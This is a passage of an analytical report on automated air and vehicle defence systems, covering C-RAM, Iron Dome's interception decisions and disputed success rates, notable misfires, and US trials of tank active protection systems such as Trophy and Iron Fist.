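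C-RAM's success rate at Kabul depends on which rockets are counted. It stopped one of the five aimed at the airport, or 20%. But three landed outside the airfield, where the gun may have had no reason to engage. It stopped one of the two that threatened the airfield, or half, and the other did no harm. Single successes are also more likely to reach the public. The Ohio National Guard (2017), for instance, published an article praising the skill of its crew at Bagram in Afghanistan, which it reported had neutralised an insurgent's round within seconds.

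### Baghdad in 2026

C-RAM returned to the news with the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026. On 7 March, air defences intercepted rockets fired at the US embassy in Baghdad, according to security sources quoted in Channels TV's *Rocket Attack Intercepted Over US Embassy In Baghdad* (2026). A week later, a strike hit the embassy's helipad (Fortune, 2026).

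The clearest account of the gun in use comes from the attack of 17 March, when a Reuters witness saw C-RAM shoot down two drones while a third struck inside the compound. Iraqi security sources told Reuters that the attack involved rockets and at least five drones. A security official quoted in *Drone, rocket attack targets US embassy in Baghdad* (2026) reported three drones and four rockets, with at least one drone crashing inside. The count of two drones shot down out of three therefore covers only what one person could see and excludes the rockets.

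Attacks continued after the spring. On 27 October, Mahmoud's *Loud bang as drone is intercepted in Baghdad* (2026) reported that a drone had been brought down near the Green Zone, the fortified district that contains the embassy. The same day, *العراق* (2026), from the Egyptian news site Vetogate, reported that the embassy's defences had shot down two drones. Neither report identifies the weapon, so these interceptions cannot be attributed to C-RAM.

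Drones were a recent addition to the crews' work. When Meador visited a training exercise in January 2020, each crew got two practice scenarios and two live attempts against small drones. The instructors certified soldiers against rockets and mortars, but offered the drone training only to familiarise them with the threat. Army testers also tested how well the gun's updated software worked against drones.

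### Missed shells, false alarms and falling debris

Some shells got through because no radar at the base detected them. Walker reports that this happened many times in Iraq, even though a radar at another base had detected the same attack. The programme responded by linking more than 40 sensors across six major bases so that one base could warn another. This improved the warnings, but a gun still cannot aim until its own radar finds the shell. Aircraft overhead, maintenance and a shortage of guns left further gaps in the defence.

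False alarms are harder to assess, because Van Rassen described the 1,500 warnings as warnings of incoming attacks and gave no separate count of false ones. Comparing reports from several radars should remove some errors, and limiting each alarm to the zone in danger means fewer people take cover unnecessarily. It makes sense to warn people on weaker evidence than firing the gun would require, because a mistaken alarm interrupts work or sleep for a few minutes, while a mistaken burst sends hundreds of explosive rounds over a town.

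Sergeant First Class Eric Torres, who had worked with C-RAM since 2005, said that nearly 200 engagements in Iraq had caused no civilian casualties, and he credited the self-destructing rounds. This is encouraging, but 200 engagements is a small sample. Even if every injury had become known, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or three engagements causing injury in every 200, at 95% confidence. Soldiers inside a base may also never hear about an injury a kilometre outside it.

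Responsibility for harm from an interception can be hard to assign. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm in war, found that debris from an intercepted drone injured at least two people in Baghdad's Al-Shaljiya neighbourhood on 30 March 2026. Local media also reported damage to three cars. A police official said that Iraqi air defences had intercepted the drone on its way to the US embassy, but one Facebook account blamed projectiles from the embassy's defences. Airwars classes the incident as contested, so it is not a confirmed C-RAM failure. Most local reports blamed wreckage from the drone, which self-destructing ammunition does not protect against.

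## Iron Dome, which rockets to intercept and who decides

An Iron Dome battery does not try to intercept most rockets. In the 2014 war between Israel and Hamas, militants in Gaza launched about 4,500 rockets and mortar shells, and CSIS reports that Israel selected only about 800 for interception. Software identifies which rockets threaten a defended place, with little human input. Accounts conflict on who then orders the interceptor launch, but the people who have run the batteries say an officer decides.

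### Predicting where a rocket will land

Once an unguided rocket's motor burns out, only gravity and the air change its path. The radar measures the rocket's position and speed repeatedly, and the software fits a curve to the measurements and extends it to the ground. Without air resistance, a rocket travelling at speed v and angle θ lands at a distance of

R = v² sin(2θ)/g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Because the speed is squared, an error of 1% in v moves the predicted impact by about 2%, or 400 metres for a rocket with a range of 20 km. Drag, wind and small defects in the rocket add to the error, while further radar measurements reduce it.

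The prediction is therefore an area on the map. *The Irony of the Iron Dome*, a law journal article by Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016), calls this area the "polygon" and explains that the system intercepts the rocket if the polygon includes a populated place. If it doesn't, the system recommends that the operators save their ammunition, according to AFCEA's *Iron Dome and the Next Anti-Missile Weapon*.

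Israel does not publish the error margins it uses, so the numbers in this example are invented. Two rockets are flying towards a town. Prediction errors along their path follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 400 metres. The battery engages any rocket predicted to land in the town or within a margin M of 800 metres from its edge.

- Rocket A should land 1,500 metres short of the town, so the battery ignores it. It would have to fly 3.75σ further than predicted to reach the first houses, and the chance of that is about 1 in 11,000.
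- Rocket B should land 300 metres short, so the battery engages it. An error of only 0.75σ would carry it into the town, and the chance of that is about 23%. Roughly three times out of four, the interceptor would destroy a rocket that was going to hit a field.

To see what a wider margin costs, imagine 100 rockets whose predicted impact points lie evenly across the last 2 km before the town. On average, eight of them will actually reach it. The number that the battery ignores but that hit the town is

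nσ[φ(z) − zQ(z)]

where n is the number of rockets per metre (0.05), z is M/σ, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Q(z) is the chance of an error larger than z standard deviations. With one interceptor per rocket, the results are:

| Margin M | Interceptors fired | Interceptors spent on harmless rockets | Ignored rockets that hit the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
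| 400 m | 20 | 13.7 | 1.7 |
| 800 m | 40 | 32.2 | 0.17 |
| 1,200 m | 60 | 52.0 | 0.01 |

Iron Dome's Tamir interceptor costs roughly $50,000 (Greenberg, 2026, *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam*). Widening the margin from 400 to 800 metres therefore costs $1 million and stops about 1.5 more rockets, if every interceptor works. Widening it by another 400 metres costs another $1 million but stops only 0.16 more rockets, or about $6 million per rocket stopped. Better tracking is more efficient, because if σ fell to 200 metres, a 400-metre margin would let through fewer than 0.1 rockets for the same 20 interceptors. But more tracking takes time, and the crew may have few seconds to spare.

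The air force adjusts how readily it intercepts. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, then commander of Israel's air defences, said in 2018 that in quiet periods he would intercept threats that he would let pass in an emergency, and would fire two interceptors at one threat if necessary (Zitun, in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*). A year earlier he had said that in a full war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, crowded cities and important assets would have priority over open, thinly populated areas. These choices, made before any rocket is launched, determine which rockets count as threats.

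### Choosing a launcher

According to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, after the software marks a rocket as a threat, it calculates more than 800 possible interceptions of that rocket within a few seconds. Each combines an interceptor, a launcher and a firing unit. The software looks for a combination that destroys the rocket outside the protected area, respects no-fire zones, limits damage on the ground and keeps clear of friendly aircraft.

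The software then displays its preferred solution and prompts the operator to approve a launch. The operator can approve that solution, pick another from the list or order the use of a particular launcher. The screen shows where each rocket came from, where it is, where it is expected to land and where the interception is expected to take place. After approval, the Tamir flies towards the planned meeting point, receiving corrections from the ground by data link. In the last part of the flight, its own sensor finds the rocket, and its warhead explodes close to the target.

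Commanders may soon be able to choose a laser instead of a missile. Greenberg reports that in tests announced on 30 June 2026, Israel ran its Iron Beam laser from Iron Dome's battle management centre, a step towards letting commanders switch between the two according to the threat, availability and cost. A laser shot costs a few dollars, so a battery could afford a much wider margin. Time would then limit how many targets it could engage, since Iron Beam needs four to five seconds on each one and could destroy at most 12 to 15 a minute.

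### Who approves the launch

Defense Update describes a system with a human in the loop, but other accounts differ. The most detailed first-hand account comes from Lieutenant Dima Kisilov, an Iron Dome officer interviewed in Ynetnews' *Trigger fingers*. Three accounts from 2026 cover Israel's missile defences more broadly: All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona*, a Jerusalem Post interview with Ran Kochav, a former air defence commander, and an article on the Hebrew news site Ynet.

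| Date | Source | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | Defense Update | The software proposes a launch and an operator approves it |
| Undated | AFCEA | The system makes recommendations to its operators, though a legal scholar calls it the closest thing to "real automation" |
| 2016 | Richemond-Barak and Feinberg | The system identifies, tracks and engages targets "without human interference" |
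| April 2017 | Kisilov, in Ynetnews | An officer decides within 15 seconds, and "there's no such thing as auto-pilot" |
| March 2018 | Haimovich, in Zitun | "We had five seconds to decide" |
| 2021 | CEPA | The system acts within parameters that people programmed beforehand |
| March 2026 | All Israel News | The choice between defence systems is "largely automated", under air force policy |
| March 2026 | Kochav, in The Jerusalem Post | Commanders choose the interceptor in real time |
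| November 2026 | Ynet | Soldiers decide in fractions of a second, because the systems are not automatic |

Kisilov, Haimovich and Kochav, who have all worked in air defence, describe people making the decisions. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg make the strongest claim for automation, but they are defining a legal category of "intelligent defense systems", not describing what a crew does at the console. CEPA's account is compatible with human approval, because parameters can govern which rockets the software flags while a person still orders the launch.

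The March 2026 report that the choice of defense system is "largely automated" may reflect a misunderstanding. Ynetnews' *Why Israel's defense shield failed over Dimona and Arad* reports that "the air defense array" chooses the system under a policy set by the air force commander, taking account of stockpiles, active batteries and other operational considerations. All Israel News lists the same considerations in almost the same words, but adds that the decision is largely automated. The "array" is the branch of the air force that runs the batteries, so it includes people as well as computers. The All Israel News sentence is also about choosing between Iron Dome and other systems, not approving an Iron Dome launch.

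Kisilov's account shows what approval involves. Late one evening in February 2017, he was on shift near the resort of Eilat with another soldier, a technician and two trainees when four targets appeared. The radar also picks up birds and clouds, so he had to judge whether these were rockets, and then whether they threatened Israel or were part of the fighting inside Egypt's Sinai Peninsula. He asked the technician, whose screen showed slightly different data, what he saw. They agreed, and Kisilov ordered the interception. This took 14 seconds, and he had no time to consult a superior. He seems to have made one decision for the whole barrage.

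How a crew handles four rockets on a quiet night is weak evidence of how it handles an attack with dozens. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that crews may also act only as supervisors, but no account in the table reports that an Iron Dome battery was in automatic mode during a particular attack. The evidence best supports the conclusion that an officer approves launches against small attacks. In a saturation attack, crews may approve interceptions in groups or switch to automatic mode, but the public evidence does not show which.

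### Interception rates

As with C-RAM, the success rate depends on which rockets are counted. In the November 2012 fighting, the Israeli military counted 1,506 rockets fired from Gaza: 152 fell inside Gaza, 875 landed in open areas, 58 hit urban areas and 421 were intercepted. Iron Dome therefore stopped 28% of all the rockets fired, but 88% of those that threatened urban areas, if the software's predictions were right. Official rates almost always count only the rockets that threatened urban areas.

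The table gives the main claims for later campaigns. The May 2021 figures come from CSIS and from Lappin's *Iron Dome sustains interception rate*. Ynetnews' *IDF probe finds, fixes Iron Dome glitch during Gaza barrage* covers the May 2023 fighting. Reuters' *Iron Dome nearly 99% effective against incoming missiles* (2026) reports a claim by the chairman of Rafael, the state-owned company that makes the system.

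| Campaign | Launched | Denominator of the rate | Claimed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2014 | About 4,500 rockets and mortar shells | About 800 selected for interception, of which 735 shot down (CSIS) | About 90% |
| Gaza, May 2021 | 4,070 by 20 May (Lappin) | Rockets selected for interception, number not given | About 90% |
| Gaza, May 2021, unofficial analyses | Over 4,000 | 1,500 approaching populated areas, of which 1,428 shot down (CSIS) | 95% |
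| Gaza, May 2023 | Not given | Not given; covers only the period after a repair (Ynetnews) | 90.5% |
| Hamas and Hezbollah, October 2023 to May 2026 | About 40,000 | Not given (Reuters) | Nearly 99% |

An increase from 90% to 99% would cut the number of threatening rockets that get through from 100 in every 1,000 to 10. Rafael's chairman didn't say how many rockets were engaged, so outsiders can't check the claimed improvement.

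Interception rates from the wars with Iran combine the results of several systems. Israel's defence ministry claimed that its defences stopped 99% of Iranian drones in June 2025. According to Janes, the ministry partly credited upgrades to Iron Dome and to David's Sling, a system for heavier rockets and cruise missiles. In the 2026 war, the air force reported stopping 92% of about 440 ballistic missiles by 22 March, but Iron Dome plays only a small part against those. More than 3,800 missiles and drones also came from Lebanon during the fighting, according to the Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli think tank whose count Israel National News published. Many of these were the short-range threats that Iron Dome handles, but the count does not include a separate interception rate for the system. Federico Borsari, a defence analyst, told The New Arab that Israel had released "only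 fragmentary data".

### The dispute over the rates

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Richard Lloyd, an American warhead engineer, studied videos and photographs of interceptions and argued that the real rates in 2012 and 2014 were far lower. An interceptor has to break up the rocket's warhead, because a rocket with a damaged casing can still fall on a town and explode. They argued that this generally requires the Tamir to meet the rocket almost head-on, and that the smoke trails showed many interceptors approaching from the side or behind. In 2014, Lloyd put the effective rate at 30 to 40% and Postol put it below 5%.

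Their suspicion had a precedent. In the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot batteries were initially said to have stopped 95% of Iraq's Scud missiles. The official figure later fell to 59%, and some outside analysts estimated less than 10%. Israeli counts for 2012 also differed, with the military reporting 58 hits on urban areas and the police reporting 109. Using the police figure lowers the interception rate from 88% to 79%, which is still far above Postol's estimate.

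Uzi Rubin, an engineer who once headed Israel's missile defence organisation, answered the critics with damage statistics. He compared 2012 with the 2006 war against Hezbollah, when Israel had no Iron Dome, and calculated that without interceptors Israelis would have filed 14,400 claims for property damage instead of 3,165. Other defenders of the system pointed out that the critics relied on amateur footage, while the military had better recordings. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg write that the challenges to the military's rates were "quickly dismissed as erroneous". But they concede that both Israel and Hamas had reasons to distort the counts and that a more accurate picture might emerge later.

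Property damage is a good test of Iron Dome because sirens and shelters protect people but not buildings, but Rubin's results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. In 2006, before Iron Dome, Israelis filed 6.7 claims for each rocket that reached Israel, but many of Hezbollah's rockets carried bigger warheads than those from Gaza. The figure was only 2.4 during the Gaza war of 2008–09, also before Iron Dome, then 2.9 in 2012 and 1.2 in 2014. Adjusted for warhead size, damage per rocket in 2012 was 32% lower than in 2006 but 10% higher than in 2008–09. In 2014 it was 75% lower than in 2006 and 59% lower than in 2008–09.

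These figures give the critics some support for 2012, when Iron Dome's effect was too small to show up clearly. The 2014 figures are very hard to reconcile with a success rate below 5%, since something other than shelters must have protected the buildings. The figures do not confirm the official 90% either, but they should be lower than a battery's own success rate because they cover every dangerous rocket, including those aimed at places that no battery defended. Rockets may also have landed in less built-up places in one war than in another. Most likely, Iron Dome stopped most of the rockets it engaged in 2014 and performed worse in 2012 than Israel claimed.

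Faults can also temporarily lower the interception rate. Defense Mirror's *Israel's Iron Dome Shoots Own Drone* reports that a battery at Ashkelon malfunctioned during a barrage in May 2021 and failed to intercept some of the rockets. The May 2023 problem was also technical and affected the first barrage, which the air force excluded from the 90.5% rate it announced afterwards.

### Machine-gun fire, March 2018

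Late on 25 March 2018, Iron Dome batteries near Gaza fired interceptors although nobody had launched a rocket. The radar had picked up heavy machine-gun bullets from a Hamas live-fire exercise. The estimated number of interceptors is 10 in Ahronheim's *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (2018), 11 in The War Zone's *Watch Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire*, and about 20 in Gross's *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*. At $50,000 each, the interceptors cost between $500,000 and $1 million in total.

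Bullets fired at a high angle follow a ballistic arc, as a rocket does after burnout. The software classified the bullets as a launch towards Zikim, an Israeli community near the border. Haimovich said the air force had raised the system's sensitivity because of demonstrations planned in Gaza, and the crew had five seconds to decide on a threat about five kilometres away. He insisted that there had been "neither a human nor technical error" and that the battery commander had decided correctly.

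The settings were the main cause. The radar detected real objects, but the software misclassified them because the air force had deliberately made it more sensitive. Policy was the second cause, since crews had instructions not to take chances with civilians' lives during quiet periods. The commander who approved the launch followed that policy, so it would be unfair to blame him, but human approval still failed to catch the mistake. Zitun reports that sirens sounded and interceptors rose one after another over several minutes, much longer than five seconds, so the crew may have had time between launches to doubt what the screen showed. The air force did not address this in its published findings.

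The false alarm also sent thousands of residents running to shelters and led Israeli tanks to shell two Hamas positions. Gross suggests that the army may have believed Hamas had fired at Israel.

### An Israeli drone, May 2021

During the May 2021 fighting, an Iron Dome battery shot down a Skylark, a small Israeli surveillance drone. The military confirmed the hit in a statement quoted in The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* (2021). According to UAS Vision's *Iron Dome Shot Down an Israeli Drone* (2021), the battery's crew had mistaken the drone for a hostile aircraft.

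The Jewish Press (2021) reported preliminary findings that the artillery corps was flying the drone, the air force ran the battery, and the drone's operator had not coordinated the flight with the air force. A source familiar with the details said the operator also failed to answer an inquiry. The battery's crew then decided to fire, in line with their protocol. They had good reason to expect an attack, because militants were launching explosive drones from Gaza and Iron Dome intercepted one for the first time during the same fighting.

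The crew misidentified the target, but the underlying fault was in coordination between two branches of the military. There is no report that the radar failed or that the software launched an interceptor by itself. A person approved the shot, and the information that would have corrected the error never reached the battery.

The military continued to shoot down its own drones by mistake. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Iron Dome’s new nemesis* describes a Tamir interceptor destroying another Skylark near the Lebanese border after air defences mistook it for a Hezbollah drone. Senior officers said that air defences had misidentified and shot down several of the same unit's drones.

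### Dimona and Arad, March 2026

On the evening of 21 March 2026, two Iranian ballistic missiles got past Israeli interceptors and hit the southern cities of Dimona and Arad, wounding dozens of people. Two days later, the military confirmed that David's Sling, a separate system from Iron Dome, had malfunctioned, according to AFP's *Israel's David's Sling system failed to intercept Iranian missiles* (2026). Early coverage, including Ynetnews' *Heavy warhead missiles slam into Dimona and Arad after interceptors failure*, had blamed Arrow, Israel's main defence against long-range missiles.

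Arrow 3 intercepts missiles in space, so other systems can try again lower down if it misses. David's Sling works at much lower altitudes, which leaves less opportunity for another attempt. The Israeli financial newspaper Calcalist reported that the military had used David's Sling that night to save Arrow interceptors in case the war dragged on. The military had recently upgraded David's Sling, which had already stopped missiles of the same type. One security official told Calcalist that Iranian missiles had to be stopped outside the atmosphere, however much Israel improved David's Sling.

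An air force official quoted by All Israel News blamed "a series of malfunctions" and denied any operational error, adding that interception was a statistical matter. If defences stopped 92% of about 440 missiles in the first 22 days of the war, about 35 got through, or 1.6 a day, so two misses in one evening were not unusual. It was unusual, however, for both missiles to hit cities.

The direct cause was a technical fault, or two separate ones, since the military's chief spokesman said the failures were unconnected (Business Standard (2026)). The military did not identify which part failed. Kochav told The Jerusalem Post that such faults can arise in the radar, the interceptor or the links between systems, so it would be premature to blame the sensor. The policy of relying on the lower system made a miss more dangerous. No public evidence shows that the operators made a mistake, although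 the military was judging its own crews.

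## Active protection systems on tanks

A tank crew doesn't have time to approve or stop individual Trophy shots, so it controls the system through what it sets up before an attack, most importantly whether it turns the system on.

### A single engagement

Lappin reports in *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats* that Trophy's four radar antennas are placed around the turret and together cover 360 degrees. They detect many objects that are no danger to a tank, including bullets and birds. Breaking Defense, an American defence news site, describes two filters. The computer first determines whether an object is a real threat and, if so, warns the crew and nearby vehicles. It then fires only if the threat will probably hit the tank. A missile that will pass over the turret triggers a warning but no shot, which saves ammunition and avoids needlessly exposing people outside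 to a burst of metal.

If the computer predicts a hit, one of two rotating launchers turns towards the threat and fires. The weapons that Trophy stops carry shaped charges, which explode against armour and drive a thin jet of metal through it. Leonardo DRS calls Trophy's projectile a "Multiple Explosively Formed Projectile", meaning that an explosive charge shapes metal into several fast slugs. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the International Committee of the Red Cross's published account of an expert meeting, a speaker describes small metal balls instead. Either way, the metal does its damage by impact and does not explode.

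Leonardo DRS says that the incoming warhead usually breaks up without detonating, but DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, lists early detonation as one of the intended results. If the warhead explodes in the air, its blast and fragments can injure people nearby.

The computer also traces the missile's path back to its launch point and sends that position to the crew and to the battle management system, the digital network that units use to share information. The crew can then turn the main gun on the attackers. According to Marine Corps Gazette's *Trophy Active Protective System* (2018), the crew play no part in the sequence until then.

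### What the crew controls

The speaker at the Red Cross meeting said that crews normally leave Trophy on for a whole operation, such as a vehicle's journey. One decision to turn it on may therefore cover several hours, during which the tank can drive from open fields into a crowded street. The crew can shut Trophy down if something goes wrong, as Boulanin and Verbruggen note, or if the commander sees civilians ahead.

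Leonardo DRS advertises that users can define adjustable "protection zones" and separate safety zones for friendly troops on the ground. Its brochure doesn't explain whether a safety zone blocks all fire in that direction, or whether a crew can change one during a fight.

Forbidding an active protection system to fire in some directions leaves the tank less protected. Suppose Trophy stops 90% of the missiles it is allowed to engage, and attacks are equally likely from every direction. Closing a quarter of the circle to protect infantry would cut the share of missiles stopped to 67.5% (0.75 × 90%). The real loss could be larger, because an attacker who can see soldiers on one side of the tank may guess that Trophy will not fire there and attack from that side.

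Crews most need this control when soldiers are getting in or out. In September 2022, senior sergeants tried Iron Fist, another Israeli system, on the Bradley, a US Army armoured vehicle that carries infantry. According to DOT&E's *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley*, they wanted the commander to be able to put chosen protection zones on standby while soldiers boarded or left the vehicle. They also asked for an alert when a shot narrowly missed, so that the crew could fire back.

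Crew members who ride with their heads out of a hatch are exposed too. Leonardo DRS's brochure labels a "crew shield" as one of Trophy's parts, but it doesn't mention an interlock that would prevent the system from firing while a hatch is open.

Infantry on foot are protected mainly by rules about where to walk. Under US doctrine, tanks and infantry protect each other in towns, which keeps them close together. In the Marine Corps Gazette article, a Marine tank adviser warns that the Marines might have to adjust their tactics to avoid hitting their own infantry, but adds that Israeli forces, whose tactics were similar, did not have to change them. John Murray, a US Army general quoted by Warrior Maven, was more worried, saying that anything that shoots off a vehicle and makes something blow up is bad for soldiers on foot beside it.

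The US Army had a chance to work out such rules at Fort Bliss, Texas, in late 2018, when a tank platoon with Trophy fought a mock battle against an opposing force. However, the exercise could not simulate Trophy's shots or assess casualties as they happened. DOT&E reported that this made it harder for the platoon to develop and judge tactics for using the system.

### Intercepting close in or further out

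A system that intercepts projectiles closer to the vehicle endangers a smaller area, but leaves the vehicle's armour to absorb more debris. Designers have made this trade-off in different ways.

Below the Turret Ring estimates that Trophy intercepts incoming weapons relatively far from the tank, at 10 to 30 metres. Infantry working with the tank may well be within that distance. The Defense Post's *US Army Tests Improved Active Protection System on Bradley* explains that Iron Fist fires a small explosive projectile that bursts near the incoming weapon and away from the vehicle. This exposes people nearby to the interceptor's explosion as well as any effects of the warhead. Boulanin and Verbruggen say explosive interceptors in general carry a high risk of unintended casualties.

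Iron Curtain, from the American company Artis, fires explosively formed projectiles at an incoming warhead when the warhead is only inches from the vehicle. Gouré (2018) writes that this is believed to reduce the danger to soldiers on foot and to civilians.

The German company Rheinmetall also favours intercepting missiles at short distances. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that its Active Defense System, the forerunner of its current StrikeShield, reacts in less than a millisecond. A missile flying at 400 m/s covers 40 centimetres in a millisecond, so the system can wait until the missile is very near. They also cite an estimate that a reaction time of half a millisecond would be enough to stop a missile launched from within 10 metres. Intercepting close to the vehicle should reduce the danger to people further away, although someone right beside it may be no safer. The reaction times describe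 the older system and are only a rough guide to StrikeShield.

In tests on the Stryker, a lighter wheeled troop carrier, Iron Curtain intercepted more reliably than it had in 2011 and 2014, but DOT&E found that even successful interceptions regularly damaged the vehicle's armour. The Stryker would have needed thicker armour to withstand interceptions at such a short distance. Debris from Trophy is less of a problem for the Abrams, the main US tank, because the tank's armour can absorb it. Light vehicles would therefore benefit most from a distant interception, but many of them carry infantry who climb in and out under fire.

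### The American trials

In October 2016, the US Army ordered a quick purchase of existing active protection systems for one brigade of Abrams and Bradleys and a battalion of Strykers. Two months earlier, the Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (2016) had questioned whether such systems were effective and safe enough to use. The trials that followed are the best independent evidence, although DOT&E keeps the detailed results secret.

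| Vehicle and system | Trial | Result DOT&E has published |
|---|---|---|
| Abrams, Trophy | 46 live-fire events, April to July 2017 | Countered two of the three classes of threat tested |
| Abrams, Trophy | 62 live-fire tests, completed by September 2019 | None in detail; classified report in June 2020 |
| Newer Abrams, Trophy | 39 live-fire tests, fiscal 2022 | Intercepted most threats |
| Bradley, Iron Fist | First phase, completed August 2018 | Intercepted inconsistently |
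| Bradley, redesigned Iron Fist | February to September 2022 | Better than before, but still with deficiencies |
| Stryker, Iron Curtain | First phase, completed March 2018 | Too few interceptions and too little protection |
| Stryker, Rheinmetall's system and a lighter Trophy | December 2018 to April 2019 | Neither immediately suitable |

The three Trophy series included 147 live-fire tests in total, but DOT&E's annual reports don't give the number of interceptions in any series, so "most" could mean 60% or 95%.

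The 2017 tests deserve the least trust. Of the 46 events, 29 checked the basic capabilities that Rafael, Trophy's Israeli maker, claimed for it. If Rafael did not expect Trophy to succeed in a planned engagement, the programme manager changed the engagement or dropped it. Rafael also installed software fixes between events. Eight events were harder, with two threats at once, foliage, or scrap metal on the ground. The other nine used dummy warheads against a moving Marine Corps tank. Most of the firing was at a bare hull and turret that could not power Trophy by itself and had plain steel plates in place of the Abrams's real armour. DOT&E concluded that any performance figures from this phase were probably optimistic. The colonel in charge publicly acknowledged that the systems had often failed to perform as advertised, according to Defense Daily's *Army's vehicle missile shields hold pending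 better testing*.

Later trials were more realistic. For the 2019 series, the Army trained its own staff to run Trophy without the contractor's help and tested the system in rain and near concrete walls. Testers still fired most live missiles at the empty shell of a tank and used dummy rounds against working tanks. At Fort Bliss, the Army fired four dummy grenades after the mock battle and gunnery practice to check that Trophy was still calibrated. In 2022, testers fired both live and dummy weapons at a fully working tank, sometimes with gunfire, other vehicles nearby or the turret turning.

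In its fiscal 2020 report, DOT&E complained that the Army had bought Trophy without officially documenting what it had to do, so there was no agreed standard for the system to meet. The first test plan for the newer Abrams also left out threats that US intelligence agencies considered relevant. DOT&E later approved a plan and judged the 2022 tests adequate, which suggests that the Army had fixed at least some of the problem. DOT&E's last detailed public verdict is in its fiscal 2023 entry, *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Packages (SEPs) and Active Protection System (APS)*, which calls Trophy effective "with exceptions for certain range conditions and engagement profiles" and leaves the exceptions to the classified reports.

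Trophy also made the tank harder to use. In June 2017, its weight unbalanced the turret so badly that crews could not turn it by hand on slopes steeper than five degrees. By that September, testers had found ways to reduce the problem. DOT&E's figures for the added weight vary by year, from 5,000 to 8,600 pounds (2.3 to 3.9 tonnes). Leonardo DRS lists only 820 kg for Trophy, so mountings and counterweights may account for much of the rest. The extra weight also made the newest tanks harder to transport and tow after a breakdown, according to DOT&E's *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Package version 3 (SEPv3) Tank*. The Army nevertheless bought enough systems for four brigades, according to Roque's *US Army receives final Trophy APS*. In 2023, the general in charge of its combat vehicles said the Army was "very happy" with the performance but found Trophy a burden to install and sustain, according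 to Defense News' *Uncertain fate for active protection on Army's combat vehicles*.

Iron Fist had more basic faults in the first Bradley trials, where some interceptors were duds and the launcher sometimes lost power. The version of the Bradley then in service did not generate enough electricity to run the system. The redesigned Iron Fist did better in 2022, in tests that included rain, mud and urban clutter, but the contractor changed the software and calibration so often that DOT&E could not judge the version the Army would buy. The Army planned to repeat the tests with production-standard equipment before a trial with soldiers in fiscal 2025, according to Defense News' *With issues resolved, Bradley to get Iron Fist protection system* (2023).

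The Army began buying Iron Fist before the tests were repeated. It had ordered small quantities by March 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *Army inks Iron Fist buy for Bradley fleet* (2024). Shephard Media's *Active vehicle protection comes to the forefront* reports a larger contract, worth $228 million over three years. At Shephard's estimate of $300,000 per system, that would pay for at most 760 systems. It is hard to tell from public sources whether the repeated tests went well, because neither DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* nor its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has an entry on the Bradley, the Abrams or active protection.

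### Combat use by Israel

Trophy has a much longer combat record than its rivals. Its first interception was in March 2011, and its main early test was the 2014 war in Gaza. Gouré counts at least 15 times that Trophy defeated an incoming weapon. The Marine Corps Gazette article reports that Hamas anti-tank teams repeatedly attacked Merkava tanks near the central Gaza Strip with several types of weapon, and that Israeli forces suffered no casualties in these engagements.

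Those accounts show that Trophy works under fire, but they don't establish how often it succeeds. Gouré gives no number of attacks, so any failures are missing from the count. Even if Trophy had faced exactly 15 weapons and stopped them all, its true success rate could be as low as about 82%, at 95% confidence.

It is also hard to isolate Trophy's effect by comparing wars. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Israel lost far fewer armoured vehicles in 2014 than in its 2006 war in Lebanon, and they credit Trophy. Trophy probably helped, but the enemy and the terrain had also changed. The Gazette article makes a similar comparison with Turkey, which lost about ten Leopard 2 tanks without active protection while fighting Islamic State in Syria. Anti-tank weapons accounted for 60% of those losses. This shows that the weapons were dangerous, but not how many of the tanks Trophy would have saved.

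The largest figures come from the manufacturer, Rafael. Its *TROPHY® APS*, promotional text for a video, claims more than two million operating hours and a kill probability above 90%. Operating hours measure how long crews had the system on, and for most of that time they were not under attack. Rafael doesn't say how many attacks the 90% covers, or whether they took place in combat or on a test range. The figure is consistent with DOT&E's finding that Trophy intercepts most threats, but DOT&E has not published a rate that would confirm it.

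### What Trophy does not stop

Leonardo DRS says Trophy addresses guided missiles, rocket-propelled grenades, recoilless rifle rounds and shaped-charge tank shells. Its list doesn't include the solid metal darts that tanks fire at each other, which have no warhead to disrupt. Mines and roadside bombs are a separate danger because they don't fly at the tank from a distance where the radar could track them.

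Trophy also had limited coverage overhead. During its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones to drop small munitions onto Merkavas from above. According to The War Zone's *Trophy Armored Vehicle Protection System Gains New Ability To Defeat Drones*, it is unclear whether the crews had Trophy switched on, so these hits do not prove that it failed to intercept the munitions. Rafael had acknowledged that Trophy was limited against steep attacks, and has since announced an upgrade to deal with them.

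Several shots in quick succession are also difficult to stop, since each launcher has to turn, fire and reload. Leonardo DRS says Trophy can handle simultaneous threats, even from the same direction. The 2017 trials included three events with two threats at once, but DOT&E did not publish separate results for them. In three successive annual reports, DOT&E also asked the Army to test how units would resupply interceptors.

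A false trigger would be more dangerous on a tank than at an Iron Dome battery, because people may be standing in front of the launcher. In 2018, Iron Dome's software misidentified heavy machine-gun bullets as rockets, and a tank's radar encounters bullets far more often. Leonardo DRS claims an "extremely low false alarm rate" but gives no number. The Army's tests with gunfire and scrap metal should have produced some evidence about false triggers, but DOT&E has not released the results.

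### Danger to people nearby

When Trophy intercepts an incoming warhead, the metal it fires, the warhead's explosion, or debris from either can injure bystanders. The metal is dangerous mainly in one direction, because the launcher aims at the threat.

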